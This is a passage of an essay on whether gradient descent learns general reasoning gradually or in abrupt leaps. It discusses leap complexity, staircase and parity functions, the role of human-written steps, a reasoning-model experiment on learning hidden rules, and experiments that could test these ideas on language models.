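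Take a solution made of two circuits (parts of a network that each do a specific job), where each circuit has ten parameters to get right and reduces the loss on its own. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that training is more likely to find this solution than a simpler one that only works as a whole. If each parameter had two possible values, guessing the two circuits separately would take at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 tries. An indivisible solution with 15 parameters would take up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768, even though it is shorter.

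The experiments on sparse parity showed that SGD doesn't guess at random, so these numbers are only an analogy. According to the essay, the difficulty of finding a single circuit also depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on the number of parameters. But a three-bit staircase has a longer description than a three-bit parity and is easier to learn, which supports the same conclusion.

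The evidence in the essay comes from small networks. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates. Another network learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. It built several circuits that each supplied some of the information about the answer. The circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared together or very close in time, which would be rare if the network simply learned one piece after another.

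This objection to the compact-core view is separate from the one about 10²⁷ steps. Even if a core is learnable, a network might learn a patchwork of shallow rules instead, because each rule improves performance sooner. The essay does not treat this as a limit on what networks can do, since later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, and many rounds of this could produce a long sequential algorithm.

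More optimistic researchers suggest that deep learning is a practical way to search for short programs. Their best evidence is that small networks have learned recognisable algorithms, including one for modular addition, from inputs and answers alone. It is hard to explain how this search succeeds, because there are 10²⁰ possible programs of 20 symbols from a ten-symbol alphabet, and gradient descent uses only information about how the loss changes near the current weights. One proposed explanation is that simple programs lie along paths of decreasing loss that lead to more complicated ones, so training can build a program instead of searching for it.

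That answer is still speculative. A network's weights vary continuously, and nobody has a precise account of where one program ends and the next begins. Parity also limits how general the answer can be, because it is a short program that gradient descent has no downhill path to under uniform inputs. If networks do favour simple programs, a simple program must also be one that can be reached in small steps, which a count of its symbols doesn't measure.

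### Small steps in training, large steps in performance

A gradualist can reasonably argue, with the qualifications above, that gradient descent can only find a core with small leaps and so will acquire it gradually. But it does not follow that people will see general reasoning coming.

A leap of 3 or 4 is small compared with 10 but still large enough to take up most of a training run. If a learner can find six of the core's ten parts one at a time but must find the last four together, then with 1,000 features the loss barely moves for over 99.99 per cent of the run, even though the learner already has the first six.

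Even with no gaps at all, the last step can carry nearly all the value. Consider

0.1z₁ + 0.1z₁z₂ + 0.1z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Each monomial adds one new variable, so the leap is 1. The squared coefficients add up to 1.03, and the last term contributes 1 of this, or 97 per cent. The first three terms together never exceed 0.3 in size, so the last term always determines the sign.

| Terms learned | Squared loss | Accuracy in predicting the sign |
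|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 50% |
| First | 1.02 | 50% |
| First two | 1.01 | 50% |
| First three | 1.00 | 50% |
| All four | 0 | 100% |

A test that scored only the sign would show no progress until the network started to learn the last term. The loss would have fallen by less than 3 per cent.

The weak terms can still decide whether a network learns the target, even when they barely affect the loss. The comparison of drift with noise that gives the leap conjecture also implies that finding a variable through a term of size ε takes about n/ε² steps. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, while the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone would take about a billion. If the weak terms shrink to 0.01, training takes about ten million steps and the last term holds 99.97 per cent of the total. At 0.001, the weak terms no longer save any time.

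The weights grow smoothly but unevenly. In the simplified system for staircases, the weight on z₄ initially grows as the eighth power of training time. Halfway through the time it takes to reach any given small size, the weight is only 1/256 of that size, and three quarters of the way through, it is about a tenth.

On long tasks, steady improvement in a single skill can produce a further jump in performance. Suppose a problem takes 50 reasoning steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time solves about 8 per cent of such problems. At 99 per cent it solves about 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent.

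A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate over Soares's prediction, expects capabilities to scale fairly smoothly, so that developers gain experience with each generation and never take too big a step. He makes an exception for large algorithmic improvements and for AI systems that improve themselves. A reply, which its writer calls uncharitable, is that he is inferring from the absence of a sharp left turn so far that there will never be one. Leap complexity offers a mechanism for smooth scaling in addition to the past trend, but it applies to what a network must learn next and does not guarantee that equal amounts of learning will bring equal amounts of ability.

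These results don't settle anything about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. Soares argues that the attractor well has a free parameter, which is what the system is optimising for, and this would hold whether the descent were slow or fast. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement about alignment to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. The leap of a target gives no information about either. Slow learning might give people more time to notice a problem, but only if they can measure the right thing.

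### Human text as a source of missing steps

The leap depends on the data as well as on the core. In the earlier example of ten inseparable parts, the training target could also include the products of the first three, the first six and the first eight. These three extra terms would reduce the largest leap to 3 and the expected training time from 10²⁷ steps to about a million, making the same core learnable.

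Human text could supply the intermediate steps for learning to reason. Training on written steps makes long parities learnable, and people write proofs, worked examples, corrections and arguments. Evolution and culture have already done much of the search, so a network that learns from text does not have to rediscover all of human reasoning from final answers. This weakens the argument that a core with large gaps must be out of reach, because the only gaps that matter are those left in what people have written.

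It also gives a reason to expect gradual learning, because a network can learn to predict each written step separately. The strength of that reason depends on how much of human thinking is written down, and Yudkowsky doubts that much of it is. "Words only trace our real thoughts," he writes, and no data set contains the underlying processes for a system to imitate. He concludes that training on imitation of human words is probably not enough to produce a powerful system, unless the system becomes capable enough to work out how the people who wrote them think.

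Both positions allow for abrupt gains. If text omits three or four consecutive steps that every competent reasoner performs without noticing, a network has to learn them together. Much of human thinking seems to run in parallel, which would suit gradient descent, but some of it may take several steps to produce anything useful. Nobody knows how common such sequences are. A network might also avoid having to learn a whole sequence at once by learning intermediate rules that happen to improve its predictions, and end up with a less compact algorithm than the one people use.

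A feature that a network learned for one task can also serve as a step towards another, so text is not the only possible source of steps. If two five-part products each help with some other task, a network that has already learned both needs a leap of only 2 to learn the ten-part product that combines them. The gaps in a core therefore depend on the rest of the training data, and adding an apparently unrelated subject could close one.

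### A system that can already reason

The results so far concern what gradient descent can put into the weights. A trained system can also learn by reasoning about the examples in its input, and the limits on gradient descent don't apply to that kind of learning.

In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They gave GPT-5-Thinking, a language model that writes out its reasoning, 200 labeled examples of an unknown rule and asked it for programs that would reproduce the labels. A separate procedure ran each program on examples the model had not seen and kept the best one. The model got no feedback between attempts, and its weights did not change.

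One of the rules was the parity of ten hidden bits. According to the recorded reasoning, the model tried simple heuristics, switched to linear algebra modulo 2, and identified the ten positions exactly. Transformers that Singhal and colleagues trained on this task with SGD fitted their training examples but remained at chance on new ones, even with 100,000 training examples. Language models fine-tuned on the task also stayed near chance, as did a model that was given examples in its prompt and asked to label new strings directly.

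The networks differed greatly in size and training, so the contrast is not a clean comparison of two learning methods. At least one of the SGD-trained Transformers had only 1.7 billion weights. Still, the contrast shows that a system produced largely by gradient descent can learn a compact rule that is hard to learn by gradient descent from the same kind of examples.

The leap conjecture does not rule this out, because it excludes networks that contain another learning algorithm from the start, like the one Abbe and Sandon built by hand. A language model that learned to carry out linear algebra by training on text is a less clear-cut example. Abbe and colleagues expect their conjecture to hold for a wider range of architectures, but only if the starting weights are regular enough to prevent this kind of emulation. Once a model can reason, its weights no longer resemble the starting weights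 assumed in the theorem.

The best argument in these results for a fast rise in capability after gradual learning is that a model that makes frequent mistakes cannot complete a long elimination. Suppose training slowly improves the model's ability to choose a method, carry it out and check the result. Once the model is reliable enough, it can work out any rule in a whole class from a few hundred examples, with no further training. The claim about a core predicts something like this, since one general ability would make many others possible.

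The experiment supports a more modest version of this claim. Linear algebra is in many textbooks, and for a task about prime numbers the model arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, another well-known method. It may have recognised the type of problem and recalled the standard solution, which is easier than inventing one. On two tasks about string structure (palindromes and nested brackets), its programs were accurate but not always exact. When the label was the parity of the output of SHA-256, a function designed to look random, both approaches stayed near chance. Reasoning gets around the particular limits of gradient descent, but it doesn't make every compact rule easy to learn. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model's ability to solve such problems grew gradually or appeared late in its own training.

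### From input bits to real skills

The calculations above treat general reasoning as a polynomial in known variables. General reasoning differs from such a polynomial in several ways, some of which make gradual learning more likely and others less likely.

The leap conjecture assumes independent inputs, but the words in a text depend heavily on one another. Dependence can supply lower steps, as it did in Daniely and Malach's data, where the relevant bits were often all equal. It can also encourage a network to rely on shortcuts that fail on other data. The conjecture also fixes the number of relevant variables, while a reasoning skill may depend on thousands. Finally, it assumes that the target and the data distribution stay the same throughout training. Developers often change the mixture of data during training, and a system that learns from its own attempts changes its data as it improves.

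The most basic obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure the leap of a real skill. For a function on bits, the monomials are fixed and we can count the new variables in each, but we have no such list for a skill such as finding the flaw in an argument. Its leap would depend on which features count as single variables, and a network's features change during training. The same skill might have a leap of ten for a network with random weights and a leap of one for a network already trained on a large amount of text.

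The ten parts and 1,000 features in the example are therefore assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The example shows that a rule with a short description can still take impossibly long to learn, and that gradient descent would not find a long indivisible rule by luck. It cannot show how large the steps toward general reasoning are, or that a compact core exists.

The human precedent has comparable problems. Soares lists several replies he has met: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, humans may not have risen so sharply above the evolutionary trend, and the decisive invention may have been culture, which AI systems can already access through text. He does not try to answer them in the essay. If culture was decisive, the sharp rise in human capability reflects knowledge accumulated over generations, and is little evidence of how compact the underlying algorithm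 is or how a network would learn it.

### Evidence from trained language models

Soares says he could change his mind about the sharp left turn if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify the thresholds but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He also admits that most of the evidence he expects to give advance warning is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting. More direct tests would examine how a particular skill develops.

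Experimenters could test whether leaps matter for language models by removing steps from the training data. In a six-term staircase with n = 1,000, removing the second and fourth terms makes the leap 2, and the expected training time is still about a thousand steps. Removing the second and third terms instead makes the leap 3, and the time rises to about a million steps. The equivalent for a language model would be to train copies on worked solutions with the same number of steps missing, either scattered or consecutive. If consecutive gaps delayed a skill far more than scattered ones, leaps would be a useful description of real learning. If only the total number of missing steps mattered, the theory would be of little use for language models.

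Copies of the model saved throughout training would help distinguish gradual from abrupt learning. Researchers would need to choose an internal measure of a skill before they knew when the skill appeared, then check whether the measure rose steadily while test scores stayed flat. A smooth total loss would not be enough to show gradual learning, because it can hide abrupt changes in many separate skills. A sudden rise in test scores would not be enough to show abrupt learning either, since accuracy on the sign of the four-term target also rises suddenly. Running the task that Singhal and colleagues used on every saved copy could show whether the share of successful attempts climbs slowly, and recording the intermediate work could show whether failures come from choosing the wrong method or from errors in carrying out the right one. Testing with unfamiliar rules, for which no textbook gives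 the method, would help separate reasoning from recall.

If a network has a compact reasoning core, the same internal machinery should serve very different tasks, such as mathematics, planning and fault diagnosis, regardless of how quickly the network learned it. If researchers could find the part of a network that improved when one of these skills improved, they could disable it and test the others. A decline in all of the skills would suggest a shared core, unless the disabled part only handled something basic, such as reading the question. If just one skill got worse, that would suggest a patchwork of separate mechanisms, at least in that network at that stage of its training.
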